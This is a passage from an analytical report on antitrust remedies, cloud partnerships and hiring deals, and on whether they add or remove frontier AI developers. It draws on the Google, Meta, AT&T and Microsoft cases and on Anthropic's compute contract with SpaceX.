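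A list of entrants and exits cannot show how many developers the market will support in the long run. Investors fund years of losses because they hope to own one of the survivors, so the present number of developers partly reflects how many investors believe they have backed one. Exits are also easy to miss. Inflection and Character.AI kept their names and some of their products after they stopped competing at the frontier, so a count of companies would still include both.

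## What platform monopoly cases did for new entrants

Training costs limit how many developers can stay at the frontier, but a newcomer also needs customers, and a dominant platform may block its access to them. A monopoly case can remove that obstacle, but several things must happen in turn before it adds a frontier developer. A court must find a breach and issue an order that survives appeal. The order must open a route to users or give rivals something they lacked. A newcomer must then use it to win customers, earn or raise enough money to train a frontier model, and choose to train one even though buying access to someone else's model is much cheaper.

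The US case against Google's search business is the best modern test, because the judge wrote AI chatbots into his order.

### How AI changed the Google search case

The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and more states followed in December. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that appear with search results. It had done so through exclusive contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and in browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion a year for these contracts, including more than $20 billion to Apple, according to *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case* (Liedtke, 2025).

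The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused both in his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025. He found too little proof that Chrome was essential to the monopoly, and thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". He also thought a ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them. The makers of Firefox had told him that losing Google's money would threaten their survival, and Apple had warned that Google might keep the money while most people went on using its search engine.

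Generative AI barely featured in the first ruling against Google. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, reports that the 2024 decision mentioned ChatGPT twice and OpenAI not at all, while the 2025 opinion named OpenAI 30 times. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Judge Mehta wrote.

Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, so Google had a motive to repeat its old tactics with Gemini. Judge Mehta therefore extended the remedies in the Google search case to AI products, although Google objected that these products lay outside the markets in the case. But the new competitors also made drastic remedies look less necessary. Mehta described the AI market as highly competitive and its leading companies as well funded, and he found no evidence that Google's store of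 search data had made its AI answers better than anyone else's.

That last finding has held up fairly well. Google came third among developers in the capability rankings of both October and November 2026, which makes it unlikely that search data gives it a decisive lead. But the finding concerns the quality of answers, not whether Google can use its hold on phones and browsers to win users for a model that is only as good as its rivals'.

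Mehta acknowledged that his decision involved guesswork, writing that gazing into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte". He said he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban if the milder remedies failed to restore competition.

### What the judgment requires

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, entered on 5 December 2025, applies to any Google AI product whose main functions include answering general questions, including the Gemini app.

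| Rule | What it could do for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Google may not pay a phone maker or network to leave out rival AI products | The phone maker can take Google's money and still install ChatGPT or Claude |
| Google may not make Gemini a condition of access to its app store | A phone maker can offer the app store without Gemini |
| Placement deals may last no longer than a year | A rival can make a new offer each year |
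| Google must share some search data at marginal cost | A chatbot with its own search engine can find and rank web pages better |
| Google must supply search results to rivals under five-year licences | A newcomer can offer good search while it builds its own |

Google must share two sets of data. The first is a list of the web pages in its index, with details such as when Google first saw each page, when it last visited, and how likely the page is to be spam, but without the text of the pages. The second is the user data behind two of Google's ranking models, which Google must hand over at least twice. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models.

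The supply of search results also has limits. In the first year, rivals can use Google's results for at most 40% of their US queries, and that share then falls. Google need not answer "synthetic queries", which don't come from human users. This could be a problem for chatbots and agents, which often turn one question into several searches. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies In United States v. Google* (2025), rivals may not use the supplied results to train large language models.

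Most of this would help an AI product look things up, but very little would make the underlying model more capable, and none of it lowers the price of compute.

To get data or results, a company must become a "qualified competitor". It must meet data security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the search markets. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Mehta deliberately added "or with", which lets in an AI company that competes with search engines without running one. He named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble renewing their certificates each year. The national security condition probably rules out Moonshot and other Chinese developers.

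The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years.

### The proposed sale of Google's AI stakes

The government's first detailed proposal, in November 2024, would have made Google sell its interests in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, including its stake in Anthropic. According to later court filings, that stake was 14% and carried no voting rights. The government worried that Google might influence challengers it partly owned, or have less to fear from them because it would profit if they succeeded.

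Anthropic opposed the government's demand that Google sell its stake in the company. It told the court that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder for the company to raise money, which would help larger competitors. The government dropped the demand in March 2025 after finding evidence that barring Google from AI investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It then asked only that Google give advance notice of future AI investments.

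Judge Mehta refused even to make Google report its investments, explaining that such a duty bore no relationship to Google's illegal conduct (reproduced in Picker's 2025 casebook, *Antitrust*). A remedy in a monopoly case has to address the violation the court found. Google had broken the law with its contracts for search defaults, and its purchase of Anthropic shares was a separate matter covered by merger law.

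The episode shows that such remedies do not necessarily add developers. Selling Google's stake would have made Anthropic more independent of Google without changing the number of developers, and that number could have fallen if other investors had not replaced Google's money. The government had good reason to hesitate in early 2025, though the risk would be smaller today because Anthropic has since raised a very large sum by selling shares.

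### What AI developers had received by December 2026

The limits on Google's contracts have been in force since February. That month, Google's lawyers told the government that the company had done everything necessary to comply, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026).

There is some evidence that such contracts had kept an AI company out. At the 2025 hearing, an executive of the AI search company Perplexity testified that Motorola had agreed to install Perplexity's app but could not make it the default assistant because of a contract with Google. The judgment bans that kind of restriction. In February 2026 Samsung built Perplexity into its new Galaxy phones, but the two companies had been negotiating since 2025, so the judgment may not have affected the deal. Perplexity also relies largely on other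 developers' models, so its success would not add another frontier developer.

Google won the biggest opportunity of the year. Three weeks before the contract limits took effect, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would power future versions of Siri.

Yearly bidding may also do little for newcomers while Google can still pay. Google's payments to Apple in one year would cover about 20 training runs at $1 billion each. A developer that could match them would already be rich enough to stay at the frontier.

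Sharing the user data has taken longer. A technical committee of five experts has to help set the rules, and its first three members started work only on 30 March 2026. In May, the US Department of Justice expected rivals to get access in "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest". The enforcers first have to choose privacy safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. In mid-August, according to the Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026), the two sides were still reviewing a proposal on how Google should cover the committee's members and staff against legal claims. If the enforcers had chosen the safeguards then, Google could still have held back the data until mid-February 2027.

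Google and the enforcers were still arguing over remedies in the autumn. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the enforcers wanted measures beyond what the judge had intended. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any AI developer had received data or search results under the judgment.

The August report also gives an idea of who might benefit. The committee's members and staff may not work for Google or its competitors for a year after leaving, and the two sides' agreed list of those competitors includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Being on this list does not make a company a qualified competitor. But the first four are already among the seven developers near the frontier, so the remedies are more likely to strengthen existing developers than to create new ones.

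All of this could still change on appeal. Google appealed in January 2026, and Mulholland (2026) argued for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to. The Department of Justice and a group of states also appealed in February (Bloomberg, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). They want to keep the monopoly finding and stop the payments to Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban, Google can buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

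Google also asked Mehta to pause the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May because the sharing was "still months away" and had not yet harmed anyone, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), but he left Google free to ask again. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides wanted the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December. The court could overturn the judgment before any rival has used the data.

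The European Union reached a similar point without having to prove a breach first. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended on 16 July 2026 with a decision under the Digital Markets Act that requires Google to share anonymised search data, including with chatbots that offer search. Google must also open its Android phone software to rival AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The data remedy has not reached rivals either, because licensing starts in January 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Licensees will have to pass external audits, but nobody outside Google will audit the costs it reports.

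### Whether open channels would change much

Rinehart (2025), in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*, doubts that these remedies can do much. Android phones in Europe began showing new users a choice of four search engines in 2020, and Rinehart cites economists who found that this changed market share by only about one percentage point. If defaults were the main source of Google's power, the effect should have been much larger.

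The European experiment was a fairly weak test, however. People were offered a choice of search engine only when they set up a new phone, and in the first version search companies had to bid for a place on the screen. People also knew Google much better than the alternatives. A chatbot that already has many users might gain more from an open default than an obscure search engine did.

Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* is more hopeful about remedies for data and search results than about those for defaults. Google can combine its index, user data and AI in one product, and the article argues that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to weaken its position without help. This argument is plausible for search but weaker for frontier models, where both companies have overtaken Google without its data.

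Critics who want break-ups regard the outcome as a failure. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, points out that a second judge also found Google guilty of monopolisation, in advertising technology, but declined to order a sale in a decision made public in September 2026. The two cases show that winning on the law does not guarantee a remedy that changes a market's structure, but they cannot show whether a break-up would have produced more AI developers. Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, and an OpenAI executive testified that OpenAI would be interested too. A sale to OpenAI would have given an existing frontier developer a very popular browser and left the number of frontier developers unchanged.

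### Meta's acquisitions and the WhatsApp chatbots

The FTC's case against Meta failed at an earlier stage. The agency sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and asked the court to make Meta sell both. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly. He found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. He rejected the FTC's attempt to treat networks for friends and family as a separate market, because Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

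The market changed while the case against Meta went through the courts, and the same could happen in a future AI case. But even a victory might not have added a frontier developer. Instagram and WhatsApp do not train frontier models, and Instagram's advertising helps pay for Meta's models. Splitting them off could have weakened one of the seven developers near the frontier without creating another.

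WhatsApp is a more direct test of access to users. AI companies had been using WhatsApp's business service to run chatbots such as ChatGPT inside the app. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026, while keeping its own assistant, Meta AI. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating Meta AI, ordered Meta in December to suspend the new terms in Italy until it reached a decision. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose a similar temporary order. In March, Meta said it would let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee of roughly 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country.

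A user who gets ten replies a day would cost a chatbot company between €15 and €39 a month in fees. Few free services could earn that much from a user, so although rivals could reach customers again, they perhaps could not do so profitably.

The Italian order came about two months after Meta announced the new terms, whereas the Google case took more than five years to reach a judgment. Temporary orders may therefore suit AI better than long trials, at least when the authority only has to preserve access that rivals already had. The Italian order most immediately helped OpenAI, which was already at the frontier, and smaller companies such as Spain's Luzia, which builds its assistant on other developers' models.

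### What the AT&T cases did

The AT&T case provides the best data on what happens after a monopoly case. AT&T's Bell System supplied most of America's telephone service and made its own equipment. The government sued in 1949, and a 1956 settlement kept the company intact but required it to license its existing patents for free. These 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force, included those on the transistor.

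Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer measured the effect of free licensing in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). Patents usually cite the earlier work they build on, so they compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of other companies' similar patents from the same years and technical fields. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the gap that opened after 1956 is that effect.

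An earlier, 2017 version of the paper found that inventions building on Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Bell still bought its telephone equipment from its own factories, so free patents were of little use to companies hoping to sell to it.

The study is strong evidence that an order can help new companies, though it counts inventions rather than surviving businesses. It also suggests a problem with the Google judgment, which gives rivals data but leaves Google free to pay for default placement. If the pattern repeats, companies may find good uses for the data in products that Google doesn't sell, but make little progress in search. The comparison also makes the judgment look stronger than it is, because Bell had to share its core technology, while Google can keep its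 algorithms and models.

A second lawsuit, begun in 1974, ended with the 1984 break-up, which separated AT&T's local telephone companies from its long-distance business. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer compared telecommunications with technologies that the break-up did not affect. Patenting by American inventors in telecommunications rose by about 19%, and companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase.

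The break-up of AT&T helped rivals in a business with very high fixed costs, which makes it the closest parallel to frontier AI. MCI and Sprint were building national long-distance networks, but many of their customers had to dial extra digits to use them. After the break-up, local phone companies had to let customers choose any long-distance company as their default. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 60% in the early 1990s.

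However, MCI had entered the market years earlier, after regulators and courts let it connect to AT&T's network. The order helped MCI, which had already started building, win enough customers to continue. Cheaper transmission technology and other regulation also helped, so the break-up accounts for only part of the fall in AT&T's share. The new structure did not last, because mergers reduced the seven regional companies created in 1984 to three by the end of 2006, and one of those had bought AT&T itself.

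### Whether the Microsoft case made room for Google

The government sued Microsoft in 1998 for using its Windows monopoly against Netscape's web browser. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000. The appeals court upheld the main monopoly finding the following year but reversed the break-up. A settlement approved in 2002 replaced it, stopping Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival software and making it disclose technical information to competitors. The settlement came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. Both of Mehta's rulings drew heavily on the Microsoft case, according to the California Lawyers Association.

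Many supporters of antitrust enforcement believe that the Microsoft case saved Google. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that Microsoft could otherwise have used its control of the browser to crush young internet companies. In the early 2000s, almost everyone reached Google through Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft was under court supervision, which gave it good reason not to block or degrade a rival's website.

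The clearest direct evidence comes from 2007, when Google complained that Windows Vista put Google's program for searching a computer's files at a disadvantage. Microsoft agreed to change Vista under the settlement. But Google was already the leading web search engine, and the dispute had little to do with its main business. A year earlier, Google had complained that the new version of Internet Explorer favoured Microsoft's search engine. The Department of Justice took no action because users could easily change the default search engine. Google kept growing anyway.

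The timing also weakens the claim. Google started in 1998 and gained early distribution through deals with Yahoo in 2000 and AOL in 2002, neither of which Microsoft controlled. Microsoft did not launch its own web search technology until 2005. When it later made its search engine the default on Windows, most people still chose Google.

Bill Gates gave a different account in 2019, when he said that the lawsuit had distracted Microsoft and that the company would otherwise have beaten Android on phones. Gates had an obvious interest in blaming the lawsuit, but if he was right, the case helped Google by occupying Microsoft's managers rather than through any rule in the settlement. The settlement restrained Microsoft, and Google grew, but nobody has shown that Google would have failed without the case.

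### From applications to frontier training

The evidence shows more in some cases than in others. In the table, "core technology" means whatever is hardest and most expensive to build, such as a long-distance network or a frontier model.

| Case | New products and applications | New producers of the core technology |
|---|---|---|
| Google search, US | Contract limits in force, but no clear case of entry because of them | None |
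| Google, EU | Search data not available until 2027 | None |
| WhatsApp chatbots | Existing chatbots regained access, for a fee | None |
| FTC v. Meta | No remedy | None |
| AT&T, 1956 | Strong evidence outside telecommunications | No measurable effect in telephone equipment |
| AT&T, 1984 | More inventions by outsiders | Helped MCI and Sprint, which had already entered |
| Microsoft, 2002 | Computer makers could install rival software | Disputed |

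Only the AT&T break-up clearly helped companies that were building something comparable in cost to a frontier model. It gave them access to millions of customers they could not easily have reached before, and most current remedies also offer access to customers.

Suppose an AI developer earns $25 a year per chatbot user and spends half of that running the service. To recover the cost of one $1 billion training run a year, it would need 80 million users. A developer willing to stay six months behind the leaders could spend about $260 million instead, and would need about 21 million users. These figures leave out research staff and failed experiments, so the true numbers would be higher.

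A channel the size of WhatsApp could in principle bring a company 20 million users. But a company that wins that many users with someone else's model has little reason to train its own, unless its supplier raises prices or threatens to cut it off, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. Until then, much of its revenue goes to existing developers. Opening a platform can therefore help keep the seven current frontier developers in business, even if it doesn't lead to a new one.

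## Cloud partnerships, minority stakes and hiring deals

Before revenue from customers could cover their compute bills, OpenAI and Anthropic relied on money from cloud providers that also build AI models. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI instead let a larger company hire their leaders. Both kinds of deal give a large company access to a smaller one's technology without a takeover, so merger law may not apply to them. Whether authorities should stop more of these deals depends on what would otherwise happen to the smaller companies.

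### How a cloud partnership works

In a typical partnership, a cloud provider buys a stake in a developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on the provider's cloud. The fullest account, the FTC staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cites public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon's first investment. It had also promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested.

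This "circular spending", as FTC staff call it, makes the stake cheaper than it looks. If the provider invests *I*, the developer spends *S* on its cloud, and each dollar of cloud service costs the provider *c* to supply, then:

net cost of the stake = *I* − (1 − *c*) × *S*

If a cloud provider invests $4 billion, gets all of it back as cloud spending, and spends 60 cents to supply each dollar of service, its net cost is $2.4 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. The saving is real only if the provider could not have sold the same computing time to someone else. In 2024 Microsoft and Amazon told investors that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, so some of the saving was probably illusory.

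The provider also risks less than the headline amount. One company told the FTC that it could resell the data centres it built for its partner, or use them itself, if the partner ran out of money.

Besides shares, the cloud provider may get a percentage of the developer's revenue, the right to sell the developer's models to its own customers, and the right to advance notice of important decisions. In return, the developer gets cash, engineering help and compute at a discount, sometimes a much larger one than the provider advertises.

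Some contracts also limit what the developer can do elsewhere. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019. At least one partnership effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model independently before it was available on the partner's cloud. A developer under such a term cannot easily use a better model to draw customers away from its investor.

A minority stake also weakens the investor's incentive to compete with the company it part-owns. If Google owns 14% of Anthropic and takes a customer worth $100 in profit to Anthropic, Google loses $14 through its shares. It still gains from competing, but a little less than it would without the stake. The effect would be much larger with a 50% stake, and it applies even if the shares carry no votes.

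### What the FTC found in company files

In January 2024, the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over documents. It published the study a year later, three days before President Trump took office. The staff left out many names and figures to protect business secrets, and they did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

The documents on why cloud providers invested are the most revealing about how these deals affect the number of developers. One respondent believed that only a few companies could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers helped developers get enough compute to stay ahead. This supports the view that the deals keep developers in business. But a cloud provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and executives at one provider agreed that paying for their own models as well made little sense. A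 partnership can therefore help one company reach the frontier while giving its investor a reason not to develop its own frontier models, at least for a time. Amazon eventually did develop its own, and is now one of the seven developers near the frontier.

Partnerships may also help the investor catch up. One provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's. In at least one partnership, employees worked inside the other company, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" because it showed what kind of data centres AI developers would need. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft could carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared, which suggests that Microsoft already had much of what a buyer would want from a takeover.

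Other developers may find it harder to get compute. In 2023 a cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. In a summary of the study, the FTC also quoted an employee's complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged "hoarding behavior". These documents suggest that a deal that secures one developer's compute can make it harder for the next one to start, although they date from a severe shortage and do not prove that any provider favoured its partner.

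All five commissioners supported publication, but the two Republicans objected to the fifth section, where the staff discussed how partnerships might affect access to compute and talent, the cost of changing cloud provider, and the use of confidential information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry.

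Holyoak (2025) agreed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* and suggested that the agency might later ask whether contracts between these companies restricted free speech.

Their objection is partly fair. The staff never interviewed rival developers or cloud companies outside the partnerships, and said they could not assess the effect on competition. But most of the fifth section describes what the contracts make possible, and the documents support that. Ferguson also accepted the underlying worry. Three days before he became the FTC's chairman, he wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the agency should make sure they did not control AI innovators to weaken that challenge.

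### The British reviews

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further than the FTC and made formal decisions on four deals. It had to answer up to three questions about each one:

1. Had the two businesses ceased to be distinct? This can happen without a takeover if one company gains "material influence" over the other's commercial policy.
2. Was the deal big enough? When the CMA reviewed these deals, the target usually needed more than £70 million of UK turnover, or the two businesses together needed at least a quarter of some UK market.
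3. Was there a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition?

| Deal | Decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | The deal was a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were both too small |
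| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but had not moved from influence to control |

The CMA did not reach the third question in any of the three partnership cases, so its decisions do not show that the partnerships were harmless. Joel Bamford, the official in charge of mergers, warned against reading the Microsoft and OpenAI decision as a clean bill of health.

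The OpenAI review took over a year, partly because the partnership kept changing. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute with a right of first refusal on new capacity. This change made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft and weakened the argument that Microsoft controlled it. Microsoft's original investment in 2019 might also have counted as a merger, but the CMA usually has only four months to act once a deal is public.

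Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection was unusual because Microsoft did not buy any of the company. The CMA still found that a team and its know-how could make up a business, and that Microsoft had acquired one by hiring nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology. It cleared the deal because few people in Britain used Inflection's chatbot. The finding gives the CMA a way to review later hiring deals, though it would still need evidence that the smaller company mattered to competition.

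Parliament has since added another size test, which took effect in January 2025. It lets the CMA review a merger if one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover. The other company can be small but must have some link to the UK. A large cloud provider could meet the share and turnover thresholds by itself. The CMA would still have to find material influence, and non-voting shares combined with a big cloud contract may not be enough to show it.

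### What hiring deals have left behind

In a hiring deal, a large company recruits a start-up's leaders and many of its researchers and pays to license its technology. Investors get some of their money back, and the start-up keeps its name and its remaining staff. The table includes the best-known deals, some with companies that never tried to build frontier models. Most prices come from press reports.

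| Deal | Price | What moved | Known action by authorities | Does the remaining company train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders, most of the staff, a licence | UK cleared it; Germany called it a merger but lacked jurisdiction; FTC reportedly investigated | No |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive, many of the staff, a licence | FTC reportedly made informal inquiries | No |
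| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two founders, some researchers, a licence | Justice Department reportedly examined it | No; it uses other developers' models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive, some staff, a 49% stake without votes | None known | It never did; it supplies training data |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, some researchers, a licence | None known | It never did; Cognition bought the rest of the company |
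| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion | Founder, other executives, a licence | Justice Department investigation | It never did; it designed chips |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Not disclosed | Chief executive, several engineers, a licence | None known | It never did; it builds voice models |

Of the seven smaller companies, only Inflection had been close to the frontier, so hiring deals seem to have removed at most one plausible frontier developer. Even that is doubtful, because Inflection had spent heavily without attracting many users.

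These deals strengthened companies already at or near the frontier. Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer became one of three leaders of Google's work on Gemini, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of Meta's AI development. After Meta invested in Scale AI, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with the company because they did not want a supplier partly owned by a rival to see what data they were buying. The deal may have harmed Scale AI's business with other developers even though Meta received no voting rights.

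A hiring deal could add a frontier developer. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to run its consumer AI, and his group later began training Microsoft's own large models. Microsoft is still not among the seven, but starting would have been harder without an experienced team.

### Why US agencies have struggled to act

An exclusive patent licence can count as an asset under the US rules on notifying deals in advance, but a non-exclusive licence normally does not, and neither does hiring someone. This helps explain why so many of the licences in hiring deals are non-exclusive. The agencies can still investigate afterwards, but by then the researchers have moved. Even if a court cancelled the licence, it could hardly order them to return to their old employer.

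Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was looking at whether companies used hiring deals to avoid merger review. The agency has not announced a case against any of them. Its broader inquiry into Microsoft has touched on the OpenAI partnership.

The Justice Department is conducting the most advanced public investigation, which concerns Nvidia's licensing deal with the AI startup Groq. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says that officials opened it soon after Nvidia announced the deal and have sent Nvidia a formal request for information. They want to know whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia says the deal rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. According to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*, Groq still operates independently.

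The department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to notify a merger is about $53,000 a day. If a court imposed that penalty from the announcement to September 2026, Nvidia would owe less than $14 million, or under 0.1% of the deal's price, which would not discourage anyone. A ruling that such deals need advance notice would matter much more, because the agencies could then examine them before the staff left.

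### Customers against an exclusive cloud contract

In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft in California over its exclusive cloud contract with OpenAI. *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* argues that Microsoft, which had a competing chatbot, used its control of OpenAI's compute to limit OpenAI's output and keep prices up. It alleges that during a price war in February 2025, ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much as competing products for the same amount of text.

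The subscribers sought triple damages and asked the court to make Microsoft sell or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

The judge dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports. Dismissal at this stage means the claim, as the subscribers pleaded it, was legally inadequate. The court did not hold a trial on whether the contract had raised prices.

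The theory has some basis. Microsoft admitted in 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, and a developer that may buy from only one supplier has to ration its product when that supplier runs short. But other cloud providers were also short of chips, so OpenAI might not have found much more capacity elsewhere. A large price gap during a price war is also weak evidence, because rivals may have been selling below cost. By the end of October 2025, the contract had changed again. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and kept about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

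### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent compute from SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX did not buy shares in Anthropic as part of the arrangement, but Anthropic now depends on another frontier developer for a good deal of its computing.

Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk, who had earlier called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", wrote that he was comfortable leasing the site because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. But SpaceX said in its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that the agreements covered capacity at both sites, including the one where it was training Grok 5.

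The terms have changed considerably since then:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, May 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery |
| Maximum total | Nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Early exit | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

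Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the original total, and 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* gives the newer one. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that either side could give notice. Musk had said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, wanted the short term.

The totals are therefore maximums. If one side gave notice on both agreements as early as possible, one would end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Anthropic would then pay at most about $18.6 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a sixth of the maximum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's own accounts showed $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, far below the $45 billion in the headlines.

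Shishene Jing, who worked on the partnership study at the FTC, sees three dangers in this arrangement. SpaceX might learn what Anthropic is working on and when it trains its models. SpaceX could also raise prices or provide worse service at a critical moment. And it might compete less hard, since it makes money when Anthropic does well.

Dependence looks like the most serious danger. At full delivery, SpaceX's fee would be about $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend about $45.8 billion under longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others in the year to September 2027. Another $213.8 billion of planned capacity depends on other companies' financing or approvals, or on cancellable contracts, and nearly all of it would arrive after that date. Anthropic would struggle to replace SpaceX's capacity within 90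 days.

But SpaceX would suffer too. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). This was about twice the share of the next-largest customer, which appears to be the US government. Cutting Anthropic off would be an expensive way to help Grok, although Musk might still do it.

The third danger is weaker in the short run because Anthropic pays a fixed monthly fee. If Grok takes a customer from Claude today, SpaceX still receives the same payment this month. SpaceX's incentive to hold back grows as the time to renew or cancel approaches.

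For now, the contract mostly helps sustain the number of frontier developers. Anthropic gets compute it could not have built in time, and SpaceX gets money that could pay for training Grok. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the third quarter. But if renting out chips keeps earning more than training models on them, SpaceX may decide to rent out its chips instead of training models. Its purchase of Cursor, which competes with Anthropic's coding tool, suggests it hasn't made that choice yet.

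### Would blocking more deals leave more developers?

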